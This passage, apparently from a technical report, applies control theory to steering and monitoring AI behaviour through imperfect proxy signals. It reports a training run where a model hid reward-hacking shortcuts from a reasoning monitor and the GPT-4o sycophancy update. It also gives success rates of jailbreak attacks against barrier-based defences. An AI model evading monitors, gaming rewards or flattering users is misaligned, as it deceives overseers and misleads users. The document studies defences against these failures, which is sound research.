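Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version for heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger. If the operator accepts only candidates with readings above a threshold and keeps raising that threshold, the average true value of the accepted candidates approaches the average for all candidates. The theorem assumes that the error is independent of the target, that its distribution is subexponential (slightly stronger than heavy-tailed), and that extreme values of the target are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors.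 If the errors instead have very thin tails and are independent of a target with no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted candidates rises without limit.

Both results describe what happens as the threshold goes to infinity. A judge that scores from 0 to 100 can't have heavy-tailed errors in the strict sense, but the table shows that a bounded error can have the same effect over the range an operator uses.

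Even if the error has thin tails, a very high proxy reading may not indicate a very high target value unless the error is independent of the target. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the target is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for candidates whose target value is within one standard deviation of the average, and is zero for all others. The error averages zero at every level of the target, yet a very high reading almost always comes from an ordinary candidate with a large error. A judge that scores extreme replies reliably and ordinary ones erratically would produce this pattern.

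To see which kind of error real systems have, Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which are trained to score replies as people would. The scores looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. The models were small by today's standards, and the researchers could search only a tiny part of the possible inputs. Earlier work had nevertheless found that heavy optimization against reward models lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors depend on quality, so that the features that earn undeserved scores also make replies worse.

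### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of shortcuts, meaning solutions that earn a high score without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

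Over the run, the frequency of hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, while features that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts by the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. An operator using the frequency of hacking-related terms as the proxy signal would have recorded a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

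Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty was computed without the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions in the original one. A model might also need fewer words for a shortcut it has used often, but mentions would then probably have fallen in the comparison run too, so this is unlikely to be the main explanation. The 26% rise in shortcuts is harder to attribute, because ordinary training for high scores can also teach a model to take more of them. The evidence comes from one small run, and the features used to identify shortcuts are themselves a proxy.

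### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes that the ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

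A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so ratings can match quality across an existing model's replies. But training on those ratings favours whatever raises them, including flattery, so the new model produces more replies whose ratings don't match their quality.

Ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have contributed to the sycophancy. It published no measurements that separate their effects. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, which is compatible with ratings acting alone or in combination with the other changes.

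The checks before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version. The results looked good, but OpenAI had also used ratings to train the model, so this test shared an error with the training signal. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive response.

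### Why integral action makes a proxy's error more binding

A fixed offset in the reading shifts the behaviour by the full offset under an integral rule, but by only k/(1 + k) of it under a proportional rule with loop gain k, which is a third at k = 0.5.

The difference matters more when the adjustment creates the error. Suppose the first two units of steering lower the assistant's sycophancy from 50 to 30. Beyond that, steering only makes the flattery subtler, so the true level stays at 30 while the judge's score falls by 5 points per unit. The integral rule with a setpoint of 20 lowers the setting to −4, where the score is 20 but the true level is still 30. The proportional rule with K = 0.05 would have stopped at −1, with both the score and the true level at 40.

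Here the proportional rule leaves more sycophancy, but the score still measures it accurately, so the operator can tell that the problem remains. The integral rule removes the last 10 points of error from the score without removing them from the behaviour. A limit of −2 on the dial would have prevented this, but the score would never have reached its setpoint.

### Staying close to a reference policy

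Developers commonly limit the damage from a flawed proxy by penalising a model for departing from a reference policy, usually the model before the adjustment. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action or reply. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, which compares each reply's probability under the new policy with its probability under the reference policy. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, taken over the new policy's replies.

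Kwa and colleagues showed that this KL penalty can fail completely when scores are heavy-tailed. If a policy produces a reply with a very high score t with probability c/t, the average score rises by about c, while the KL divergence approaches zero as t grows. Such policies exist, but training may not find them.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a stricter measure, the chi-squared divergence (χ²). It is the average of the probability ratio itself, minus 1. Doubling the probability of half the replies and dropping the rest gives a χ² of 1. If the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under the reference policy, then

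true gain ≥ (1/r)·[proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)]

with each gain in standard deviations under the reference policy. This makes it possible to calculate how far an operator can safely go. Take r = 0.8 and Gaussian scores, and suppose the new policy keeps only the best-scoring replies.

| Replies kept | Proxy gain | χ² | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best half | 0.80 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Best fifth | 1.40 | 4 | 0.25 |
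| Best tenth | 1.76 | 9 | −0.06 |

If the errors were also independent and Gaussian, the true gain in the last row would be 1.40. The guarantee is much lower because it must cover every kind of error with that correlation, including heavy-tailed ones. Rare, enormous scores cannot produce a large proxy gain at a small χ², because a proxy gain of G standard deviations requires a χ² of at least G².

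Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on several simulated tasks and on a language model. In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. Without a penalty, the trained cars blocked the on-ramps so that the motorway flowed freely. The table shows the true reward, where higher is better.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty | Trained on the true reward |
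|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

In the first three tasks, the χ² penalty applied to the whole distribution of situations and actions. That matters for insulin, where small changes in each dose can add up to very different glucose levels. For the language model, the difference between the two penalties was smaller than the variation between runs, and a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The results reported for each method also use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which an operator could not observe.

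The penalty also limits improvement. In the pandemic task, the penalised policy captured only about a tenth of the possible gain. This is a particular problem when the reference policy is already sycophantic. If its replies have an average sycophancy score of 50 with a standard deviation of 15, no policy can bring the average to 20 while keeping its χ² divergence from the reference policy below 4.

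Operators also cannot assume that cautious early training will protect later updates. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that reasoning models kept closer to their reference model during training on fixed data can exploit the reward more when they later learn from new attempts. This happens when the later stage takes the model into situations that the reward models had not covered.

### Pessimistic use of several reward models

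Another remedy is to score each reply with several reward models and distrust high scores on which they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive one formula for this:

pessimistic score = −β·log(average of e^(−r/β))

where r is each model's score. A very large β gives the ordinary mean, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. In between, the result is approximately the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. If three models give a reply 8, 8 and 2, the mean is 6, the lowest score is 2, and the formula with β = 4 gives 4.9. A reply that all three score at 6 keeps its 6 and now ranks higher.

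The formula clarifies what existing methods assume, but it cannot detect an error that all the models share. Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can do so from the scores alone. If every model overrates a reply by 3 points, it gets the same scores as a reply that is truly 3 points better.

Disagreement between judges can fall even as their average score becomes less accurate. For example, five judges might each have errors with a standard deviation of 5. If the correlation between their errors is 0.6, the variance of their average error is 17 and the expected disagreement (the variance of the scores around their mean) is 8. At a correlation of 0.9, the error variance rises to 23 and the disagreement falls to 2. A pessimistic rule that penalises disagreement would then subtract less from less reliable scores.

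*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) directly supports pessimism when choosing the best of several replies. It proves that a penalty modelled on a technique for detecting unfamiliar inputs improves the choice, but the proof covers only deliberately simplified linear and two-layer models, which the paper warns are not realistic models of language. Any such penalty also counts against good but unusual replies, and running several reward models takes several times as much computation as running one.

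### Weaker optimization

An operator can also optimize the proxy less strongly by trying fewer candidates, stopping training earlier or choosing a less ambitious setpoint. *CoT Monitoring*, a March 2025 OpenAI paper, found that adding a monitor of the model's reasoning to the training reward could produce more capable and better-aligned agents when optimization was weak.

The right amount of selection depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. With the Gaussian errors in the system-prompt example, stopping at 100 candidates instead of 10,000 loses about 5 points of real improvement. With the judge that makes rare large mistakes, raising the threshold from 3 to 4 eliminates nearly all the real improvement. In both cases the proxy signal keeps improving as selection gets stronger, so the operator needs another measurement to know when to stop.

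### A measurement kept out of the loop

The controller should never use that measurement. An audit might use human ratings of a random sample of conversations, or scores from a judge that isn't used for training, steering or choosing between versions. There is then no particular reason to expect adjustments that exploit the control signal's errors to exploit the audit's errors too, unless the two signals share them.

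Google similarly avoids training against its reasoning monitors or using their output as a training signal, to keep them informative, according to a passage from its safety report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*. The accidental penalty supports this policy, since the solutions showed shortcuts that no longer appeared in the reasoning. However, a controller that holds a good signal in reserve has to work with a worse one.

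Audits also have errors, and Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise in an audit looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges. If a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 5 and the audit's have a standard deviation of 3, the gap between their scores has a variance of 25 + 9 = 34, which makes the judge look worse than it is. A second audit solves this if its errors are independent of those of the judge and the first audit. The covariance between the judge's gaps from the two audits is then 25, which is the judge's error variance. Independence is more plausible if the audits work differently, such as an exact test and a human rating, than if both are language models.

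Holding a measurement back is also difficult in practice, because operators act on what they learn. Suppose an operator tries ten equally good designs and keeps the one with the best audit result. If the audit's random error has a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner will look about 4.6 points better than it is, on average. Because the audit was used to select the design, an unbiased estimate now requires new conversations and, if the auditor has consistent blind spots, a different auditor.

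An operator should therefore decide in advance what audit result will block a release or trigger a rollback. In the GPT-4o case, the expert testers came closest to an independent audit, and OpenAI overruled them. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative concerns, even when user tests look good.

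## Designing for bounded error

An audit measures how wrong a proxy signal has been. If the operator can use such measurements to bound the error, they can look for a controller that works for every error within that bound. Engineers call this robust control. The designer specifies a set of possible errors, finds the one that is worst for the loop, and accepts a design only if the loop stays stable and within its limits under that error.

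Suppose the assistant's response g is between 7 and 15 points per unit, the signal's scale c is between 0.8 and 1.2, and readings may arrive one batch late. An integral rule with late readings is stable only if c·g·K is below 1. The largest possible value of c·g is 1.2 × 15 = 18, so K has to be below 0.056, and an operator who wants some margin might choose 0.025. If c and g are at the bottom of their ranges, the loop then removes only 14% of the error per batch and needs about five batches to halve it. The original design, with K = 0.05 and g = 10, needed one. The operator accepts slower correction even if the dangerous combination of high c, high g and late readings never occurs. A filter designed to tolerate a noisier sensor is similarly slower to follow real changes.

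### The small-gain condition

Some reading errors grow as the behaviour moves away from the levels at which the operator calibrated the signal. A deviation then causes a reading error, the controller reacts to that error by moving the behaviour, and the new deviation causes another error. The small-gain condition requires each round of this cycle to produce a smaller deviation than the last.

Let β be the most that the reading error can grow per point of deviation. Let Γ be the largest deviation that the loop can build up from reading errors of at most 1 point. Each round multiplies the deviation by at most βΓ, so the cycle dies out if

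βΓ < 1

For the integral rule, Γ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights on past errors, which are k, k(1 − k), k(1 − k)² and so on. The sum is 1 for any loop gain k up to 1, and k/(2 − k) for gains between 1 and 2. At k = 1.8, Γ is 9, so β has to be below 0.11. This agrees with the earlier result that the loop is unstable when c·k exceeds 2, which at k = 1.8 means c above 1.11.

At k = 0.5, Γ is 1 and the condition allows any β below 1. This limit is stricter than necessary for errors that raise c, since c could reach 4 before the loop became unstable. For errors that lower c, the limit is exact, because an error that cancels each movement entirely makes c zero, so the reading stops responding and the dial never settles.

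### Control with a learned sensor

In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) applied this condition to vehicles that find their position from camera images. They first trained a model to estimate position from images, using images taken at known positions. Within some radius r of these training points, they bounded the model's error by its error at the nearest training point plus β times the distance from that point. They then designed a controller that keeps the vehicle within r of the training points.

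The argument looks circular, because the bound holds only near the training data and the vehicle stays near the training data only if the bound holds. The small-gain condition removes the circularity. Let D be the largest distance between the planned path and the training data, and e₀ the largest error at the training points. If βΓ is below 1, then

largest distance from the training data = (D + Γ·e₀)/(1 − βΓ)

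largest reading error = (e₀ + β·D)/(1 − βΓ)

Both results hold as long as the distance comes out no greater than r. (The published version of the second formula omits the β before D, but it follows from the paper's own steps.)

In the sycophancy loop, labelled batches take the place of the training data. Suppose every level on the planned path is within 3 points of a labelled level, the judge's error at the labelled levels is at most 2 points, β is 0.3 and r is 15. If k is at most 1, sycophancy stays within (3 + 2)/0.7 = 7.1 points of a labelled level, and the judge's error never exceeds 4.1 points. If k is 1.5, Γ is 3 and the bound on the distance rises to 90 points, far beyond r, so there is no guarantee.

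If β were 0.8, the distance would be 25 points even at a low gain, and no integral rule would meet the condition, because Γ is never below 1 for such a rule. The operator could label more batches and label them more carefully. Reducing both D and e₀ to 1 point would cut the distance to 10. Alternatively, the operator could use weaker feedback. A proportional rule with k = 0.4 has a Γ of 0.67 and meets the condition, given labels around the levels it reaches, but it would leave sycophancy at 41 instead of 20. Dean and colleagues describe the same conflict in general: a controller's sensitivity to measurement errors and its tracking error cannot both be made arbitrarily small.

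They also found that, for one class of systems, a better analysis could not avoid this conservatism. Whenever a system in that class fails the condition, some error within the stated bound makes the loop unstable.

In their tests, a simulated vehicle followed a fixed track using dashboard images from a driving simulator. Controllers designed with the condition stayed near the training data. Standard controllers, including LQG, drove the vehicle away from that data, and the position estimates then failed. These designs assumed that the vehicle's response to control was known exactly and that only the sensor was uncertain, whereas the operator of a language model has to estimate both the model's response to control and the sensor's error.

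### Why the bound needs so many samples

A low average error is not enough for this kind of guarantee. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) gives an example of a system whose deviations grow unless a controller corrects them. Its sensor is perfect over the tested range except at a single point, where it reads zero. The average error is therefore zero, and random testing would almost surely miss the fault. But a planned path can lead the system to that point, where the controller fails to correct the deviation. The system then leaves the tested range, and the deviation grows without limit.

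Bad readings do less harm in the running example, because sycophancy doesn't change unless the dial is moved. A bad reading at a single point would cause only a temporary error. A region of bad readings, such as a language on which the judge fails, could still keep the assistant far from its target.

To rule out such regions, the operator has to sample everywhere. With ten test points along each dimension, covering one dimension takes 10 samples, three take 1,000, and an activation space with 4,096 dimensions would take 10 to the power 4,096. Dean and Recht prove a bound for their own method, in which the loss of performance falls with the number of samples T as

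(1/T)^(1/(p + 4))

Halving the bound takes 32 times as much data when the measured state has one dimension, and about 17 million times as much when it has 20.

The relevant dimension is that of the state behind the observation. Each dashboard image in the 2019 experiments had 480,000 pixels, but the images were used to measure the car's position, and about 30,000 images near the track were enough to train one of the position models. The proof assumes that each position corresponds to one image and that similar positions give similar images.

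A model's activations depend on the topic, the language, the length of the conversation and much else besides sycophancy, and earlier sections described probes whose errors change with several of these. Everything that affects the error counts towards p, so the state has more than one dimension even if the operator only wants to control sycophancy. A pointwise bound is realistic only for a narrow family of conditions, such as one language, one product and a limited range of dial settings. Even then, the operator has to assume that whatever they left out has little effect on the error.

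The slope β is also an estimate, usually the steepest change found in the samples plus a margin. The margin shrinks as the samples get denser, but its size depends on an assumption about how smooth the error is between them.

### Barrier functions

Staying near a setpoint is more than some operators need. If they only want sycophancy to stay below 30, they can use a barrier function, B, that is positive where the behaviour is acceptable:

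B = 30 − y

The basic condition limits how fast B may fall:

rate of change of B ≥ −α·B

where α is a positive constant. Far from the limit, B is large and the behaviour may approach quickly. At the limit, B is zero and may not fall at all. A system that starts on the safe side and always meets the condition therefore stays there. In a loop that acts in batches, B must keep at least a fraction 1 − α of its value from one batch to the next.

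Controllers usually apply the condition as a safety filter, which takes an adjustment proposed by another controller and changes it only as much as needed to satisfy the condition. Suppose sycophancy is 22 and users complain that the assistant is cold, so someone proposes turning the dial up by 0.6 units, which would add 6 points. B is 8, and with α = 0.5 it may fall no lower than 4. The filter therefore cuts the adjustment to 0.4 units, and sycophancy rises to 26. A clamp would have allowed the full 0.6 units, because it acts only at the limit.

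The filter needs the true value of y. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extended the condition to a controller that has only an estimate, with an error of at most ε:

estimated rate of change of B − ε·(L₁ + L₂ + L₃·|u|) ≥ −α·B(estimate)

The extra terms account for the ways an error in the estimate can affect the filter. They measure how much three quantities can vary per unit of error: the system's own drift of B (L₁), the allowance α·B (L₂) and the effect of an adjustment (L₃). L₃ multiplies the size of the adjustment u, so a larger adjustment needs a larger margin.

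In the sycophancy example there is no drift and g is constant, so only L₂ remains. The condition then requires only that B at the estimate exceed the error bound times the amount B changes per unit of the behaviour.

Suppose the estimate of 22 could be wrong by up to 5 points. B changes by 1 per point, so the margin is 5 and only 3 of the apparent 8 points are usable. The filter lets B fall by half of that, 1.5 points, so the dial may rise by 0.15 units instead of 0.4. If the true level was 27, it ends at 28.5, whereas the ordinary filter would have let it rise to 31. If g could also change by 0.2 for every point of sycophancy, the L₃ term would raise the assumed effect of each unit on the dial from 10 points to 11, reducing the allowed rise to 0.14.

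This protection reduces the permitted range by 5 points. With an estimate of 26, the filter would turn the dial down, although the true level might be 21. If the error is large enough, the filter cannot find an adjustment that satisfies the condition. Dean and colleagues therefore work out how many labelled samples each region needs, and recommend collecting more where the barrier tolerates the least error.

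### Tests on a Segway

The method was tested on a simulated Segway that had to keep its tilt and rate of tilting within limits. When the tilt reading was wrong by 0.2, the Segway left the safe region with the ordinary filter but not with the robust one. The result was the same when a model trained on 800 labelled camera images estimated the tilt. The largest error in the run with the robust filter was 0.201, just over the assumed bound of 0.2, so the formal guarantee did not strictly cover that run, even though the Segway stayed in the safe region.

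Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, repeated the comparison on a real Segway driven at 1 metre per second towards a wall of boxes. The Segway had to stay within 2 metres, so the barrier was 2 minus its position, with a steepness of 1. They set the error bound for the camera's position estimate at 0.4 metres after comparing the estimate with data from a motion-capture system. With the ordinary filter, the true position crossed the limit after 6.7 seconds, although the estimated position stayed within it. With the robust filter, both positions stayed within the limit.

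A Segway can't stop instantly, so the controller also simulated a braking manoeuvre one second ahead and required every point of it to be safe. If an AI behaviour carries over from one turn to the next, its controller would need to check future turns in a similar way, because limiting the current adjustment does not prevent delayed effects from earlier ones.

### Robustness without a known bound

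In *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025), the designer does not need to know ε in advance. The idea is that an error in the estimate harms the system only by making the controller choose the wrong adjustment. The method therefore strengthens the barrier condition by an amount that depends on w, how strongly an adjustment moves B:

extra margin = γ₁·w + γ₂·w²

If the adjustment is wrong by no more than γ₁, the original limit holds. If the error is larger, the system can violate the limit, but only by a bounded amount that γ₂ controls. For example, with γ₁ = γ₂ = 1 and α = 0.5, errors of up to 1 unit cause no violation, and errors of 3 units let B fall to −2 at worst.

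Nanayakkara and colleagues warn that making both numbers very large can backfire, because a controller with strong robustness terms may change its output drastically in response to a tiny change in the estimate. The tolerated estimation error is γ₁ divided by the steepness of the controller. If doubling γ₁ makes the controller three times as steep, the tolerated error falls by a third. They suggest starting with small values and raising them gradually.

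Large values of γ₁ and γ₂ also impair performance when errors are small. In a simulation, a robot had to follow a winding path without leaving a corridor. With the ordinary filter, it left the corridor even when estimation errors were as small as 0.1. With γ₁ = γ₂ = 2, it stayed near the middle of the corridor instead of following the path. The operator also still needs a bound on the error to know which guarantee applies. Finally, the method guarantees that a suitable controller exists only if adjustments have no limit, but a steering dial has one.

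In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) trained a network to supply the extra margin. The network takes the estimate and its error bound as inputs. It first learns to imitate a slower method that searches for the worst case, and training on simulated journeys then reduces the margin wherever it is larger than necessary. In 1,000 simulated drone flights with large estimation errors, the ordinary filter caused collisions or other violations in 17.7% of flights. The filter from the 2025 paper did so in 15.5% or 3.8%, depending on its settings, and the learned filter in none. The learned filter took 0.57 milliseconds per step, compared with 0.47 for the ordinary filter.

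They also ran a robot dog past two obstacles, with an error of 15 centimetres added to its estimated position. It avoided both in all ten runs with the learned filter and in seven of ten with the ordinary one. Ten runs are too few to establish a difference that size, but the learned filter also did better in the simulations. The learned margin has no formal guarantee away from its training data, so the method loses some of the certainty that a barrier is meant to provide.

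Filters that demand an adjustment safe for every possible state had a different problem. When the robot could be on either side of the obstacle's centre, no single direction was right, so it hesitated or timed out. An operator faces a similar problem when they can't tell whether a conversation belongs to the group in which steering has the opposite effect. No nonzero adjustment improves both kinds of conversation, so a worst-case rule may make no adjustment.

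### Barriers inside language models

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses a barrier to stop language models from complying with harmful requests. Its method, BarrierSteer, trains a small neural network on activations from one layer, so that the network's output is positive for safe replies and negative for harmful ones. Every token in a reply gets the label of the whole reply. At each new token, the method takes the change in the activation since the previous token and adjusts it as little as possible to satisfy the barrier condition. A formula gives the adjustment directly, so a correction takes 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 191 milliseconds for an earlier method that searched for one.

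The table shows results without and with BarrierSteer. The attacks are attempts to make the model produce harmful text, and the adaptive attack adjusts to the defence.

| Model | Standard attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Harmless prompts refused | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% → 0% | 70% → 53% | 28.0% → 32.0% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 20.4% → 21.0% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
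| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 41.6% → 43.4% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 27.6% → 29.4% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

The standard attacks were also used in training, though with different harmful requests. The adaptive attack, which was not used in training, still succeeded about half the time on Gemma, with large differences between runs. Steering also halved the share of maths problems that Qwen solved. Weaker steering did not prevent this, and three other steering methods caused a similar loss.

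These tests set the constant α to 0.01, so a state outside the safe region has to recover only about 1% of its shortfall per token. Raising α to 1 on Qwen cut the success rate of adaptive attacks to 2.7%, but the model then refused 77% of harmless prompts and its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 55.7 to 37.8.

Designers can combine barriers for different kinds of harm by taking a smooth version of their minimum. Tran and colleagues trained one barrier for each of 14 categories of harm. On average, a single barrier reduced Qwen's rate of harmful replies from 22.8% to 4.7%, and all 14 together reduced it to 0.9%.

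The formal guarantee is local and assumes that the activation moves smoothly over one step, whereas the real next activation depends on which token the model picks. It also assumes that the learned barrier correctly separates safe from harmful states. The method's threshold could serve as a margin for errors in the barrier, but Tran and colleagues set it to zero.

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) introduces BRT-Align, a method that predicts where the current activation will lead, whereas a barrier reacts to where it is now. The method is based on reachability analysis, which identifies the states from which a system will end in failure. Karnik and Bansal train a network to estimate the lowest safety score that the rest of the reply will reach. If the estimate falls below a threshold, BRT-Align tries small random changes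 to the activation and keeps the one with the best predicted outcome.

On Llama 2 7B, one version detected 98% of replies that would become offensive and wrongly flagged 25% of the others. If 14% of replies were offensive, about six in ten of its warnings would be false alarms. Its first correct warnings came after 7 to 12 tokens on average, depending on the model. When prompts that had led to offensive replies were run again with steering, between 54% (Falcon 7B) and 85% (Qwen2 1.5B) of the new replies were inoffensive.

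Replies also became less related to their prompts. In one example, steering replaced a description of sexual violence with a question about being in the shoes of a snowstorm. The same offensive-language classifier defined failure during training and measured success afterwards, so nonsense counted as safe. The analysis also assumes that the model always picks its most likely next token. Most deployed assistants choose at random among likely tokens, so one state can lead to both safe and offensive replies.

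### Recovery instead of refusal

When an agent acts in the world, blocking an unsafe action may also be unsafe. If an AI system driving towards an obstacle refuses to steer, the car crashes. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) therefore pairs a monitor with a fallback policy that tries to recover. It defines failure by outcomes rather than by text, such as a collision when driving or a bank balance below the user's monthly cost of living when shopping.

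The monitor estimates the closest the agent will come to failure if it takes the proposed action and then does its best to stay safe. Suppose the user needs 2,000 dollars a month and has 2,500. A subscription that costs 400 now leaves 100 to spare, but an unavoidable second payment of 150 would leave the user 50 short. A filter that checked only the current balance would allow the purchase, whereas the monitor should give it a value of −50 and hand over to the fallback policy, which might choose a cheaper item.

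Pandya and colleagues trained the monitor and the fallback policy together by reinforcement learning in simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance. They report that the monitors were more accurate than guardrails trained on text labels, and that the whole system balanced safety and task performance better than flag-and-block guardrails. A single guardrail can protect different agents without access to their weights.

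The guarantee would be exact if the monitor's values were exact, but training makes them approximate in a way that favours the present. To help learning converge, the method uses

value = (1 − γ)·(margin after this action) + γ·(the lower of that margin and the best later value)

with γ between 0 and 1. If the margin after the action is 10 and the best later value is −1, failure is unavoidable once the agent has acted. With γ = 0.9 the formula gives 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, which is positive, so the monitor would allow the action. With γ = 0.99 it gives −0.89 and the monitor would intervene. BRT-Align's reinforcement-learning version uses a similar formula. The guarantee also depends on the agent's text description of the world containing what matters. A monitor can't protect a bank balance from a payment that the description leaves out.

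### The learned barrier as a proxy

In the Segway experiment, the barrier was 2 minus the position, which is positive when the Segway is less than 2 metres along. Only the position estimate was uncertain, and a motion-capture system could measure its error. In BarrierSteer, software reads the activation exactly, but the barrier is a classifier trained on labels, and no one has bounded the difference between its output and actual harm. Keeping that output positive therefore means controlling a proxy, with the same risk that the controller reaches states where the proxy is wrong.

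A barrier limits that risk somewhat, because it acts only when the signal is bad and makes the smallest correction it can. A controller that pushed every reply towards a higher score would have more opportunity to exploit errors. But an attacker can still search for harmful replies that the barrier scores as safe. The adaptive attacks may have succeeded partly in this way, though the weak correction at α = 0.01 could also explain some of the successes.

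Outcome-based guardrails are closer to the Segway. Someone can check a bank balance or a collision, so defining failure by one adds little error, and most of the remaining error comes from the prediction. This is a reason to define failure by a measurable outcome wherever one exists. Flattery and offensive language have no such outcome, so an operator has to compare the barrier with independent labels, including labels for steered replies near its boundary.

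Those labels can support only a statistical bound. If an independent auditor finds no harmful replies in a random sample of 300 that the barrier rated safe, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful replies among those rated safe is below about 1%. Conformal calibration gives a similar guarantee for the size of a reading error. Neither guarantee rules out a small region where the barrier is always wrong, and an attacker who finds that region can return to it in every conversation.

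## Keeping the loop calibrated in operation

A statistical bound holds only for conversations like those in the operator's sample. After deployment, the users change and developers update the model. The operator therefore has to set thresholds from labelled data and then keep them up to date, even though labellers make mistakes and labels may be late or missing.

### Setting an alarm threshold

Suppose a monitor scores the safety of an assistant's replies at each step of a conversation and raises an alarm as soon as the score falls below a threshold λ. The operator wants at most 5% of safe conversations to trigger an alarm, and has scores for 199 conversations that people labelled safe. Choosing the λ that would have flagged 5% of them is slightly too optimistic, because it fits the threshold to that sample.

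Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), corrects for this by adding one imaginary false alarm. If F of the n safe conversations would have caused an alarm, the operator chooses the highest λ for which

(F + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the target rate. With n = 199 and ε = 0.05, F can be at most 9. With fewer than 19 conversations, no useful threshold meets the condition. For a loss that isn't simply yes or no, F becomes the total loss and the 1 in the numerator becomes the largest loss that one conversation can cause.

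The proof assumes that calibration and deployment conversations are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The next safe conversation is then equally likely to have any rank among all 200. It causes a false alarm only if its lowest score is among the 10 lowest, so the probability is 10/200, or 5%. If the users or the model change in deployment, the ranks are no longer equally likely and the guarantee fails.

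The 5% is also an average over calibration samples. With 199 conversations, the true false-alarm rate varies between samples with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points and exceeds 5% in about 46% of them. An operator who wants to be 95% confident of staying below 5% can allow only 4 false alarms in the sample. That lowers the expected false-alarm rate to 2.5%, but the monitor will miss more unsafe conversations.

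The formula needs a loss that moves in only one direction as the setting changes. False alarms meet this condition because raising the alarm threshold can only add more of them. The loss may not meet it when the setting is a steering dial. On the response curve measured earlier, sycophancy fell to 25 and then rose again. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when the condition fails, the true risk can be almost as high as the maximum possible loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to such losses, provided that adding or removing one example hardly changes the chosen setting.

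### How well a single threshold works

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of monitor on language models. In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral 7B worked through mathematics problems step by step, with Claude solving 90% of them and Mistral 26%. The monitor's score came from a process reward model, which estimates whether each step of a solution is correct. The researchers compared this monitor with a more elaborate one, the e-valuator, which learns how scores are distributed at each step and accumulates evidence over the solution.

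The single threshold kept false alarms within the target, but one version of the e-valuator exceeded the target on Mistral when it was set at 5% and 10%. The e-valuators tended to catch more wrong solutions, but much later than the single threshold, which raised its correct alarms about halfway through a solution on average. Early alarms leave the control loop time to stop or correct the reply.

Detection depended heavily on which score was used. A verifier trained for the task caught nearly all the harmful replies in FineHarm, a dataset of harmful exchanges. Llama Guard, a general-purpose classifier, caught less than 80% of the successful attempts in conversations where people had tried to provoke harmful answers.

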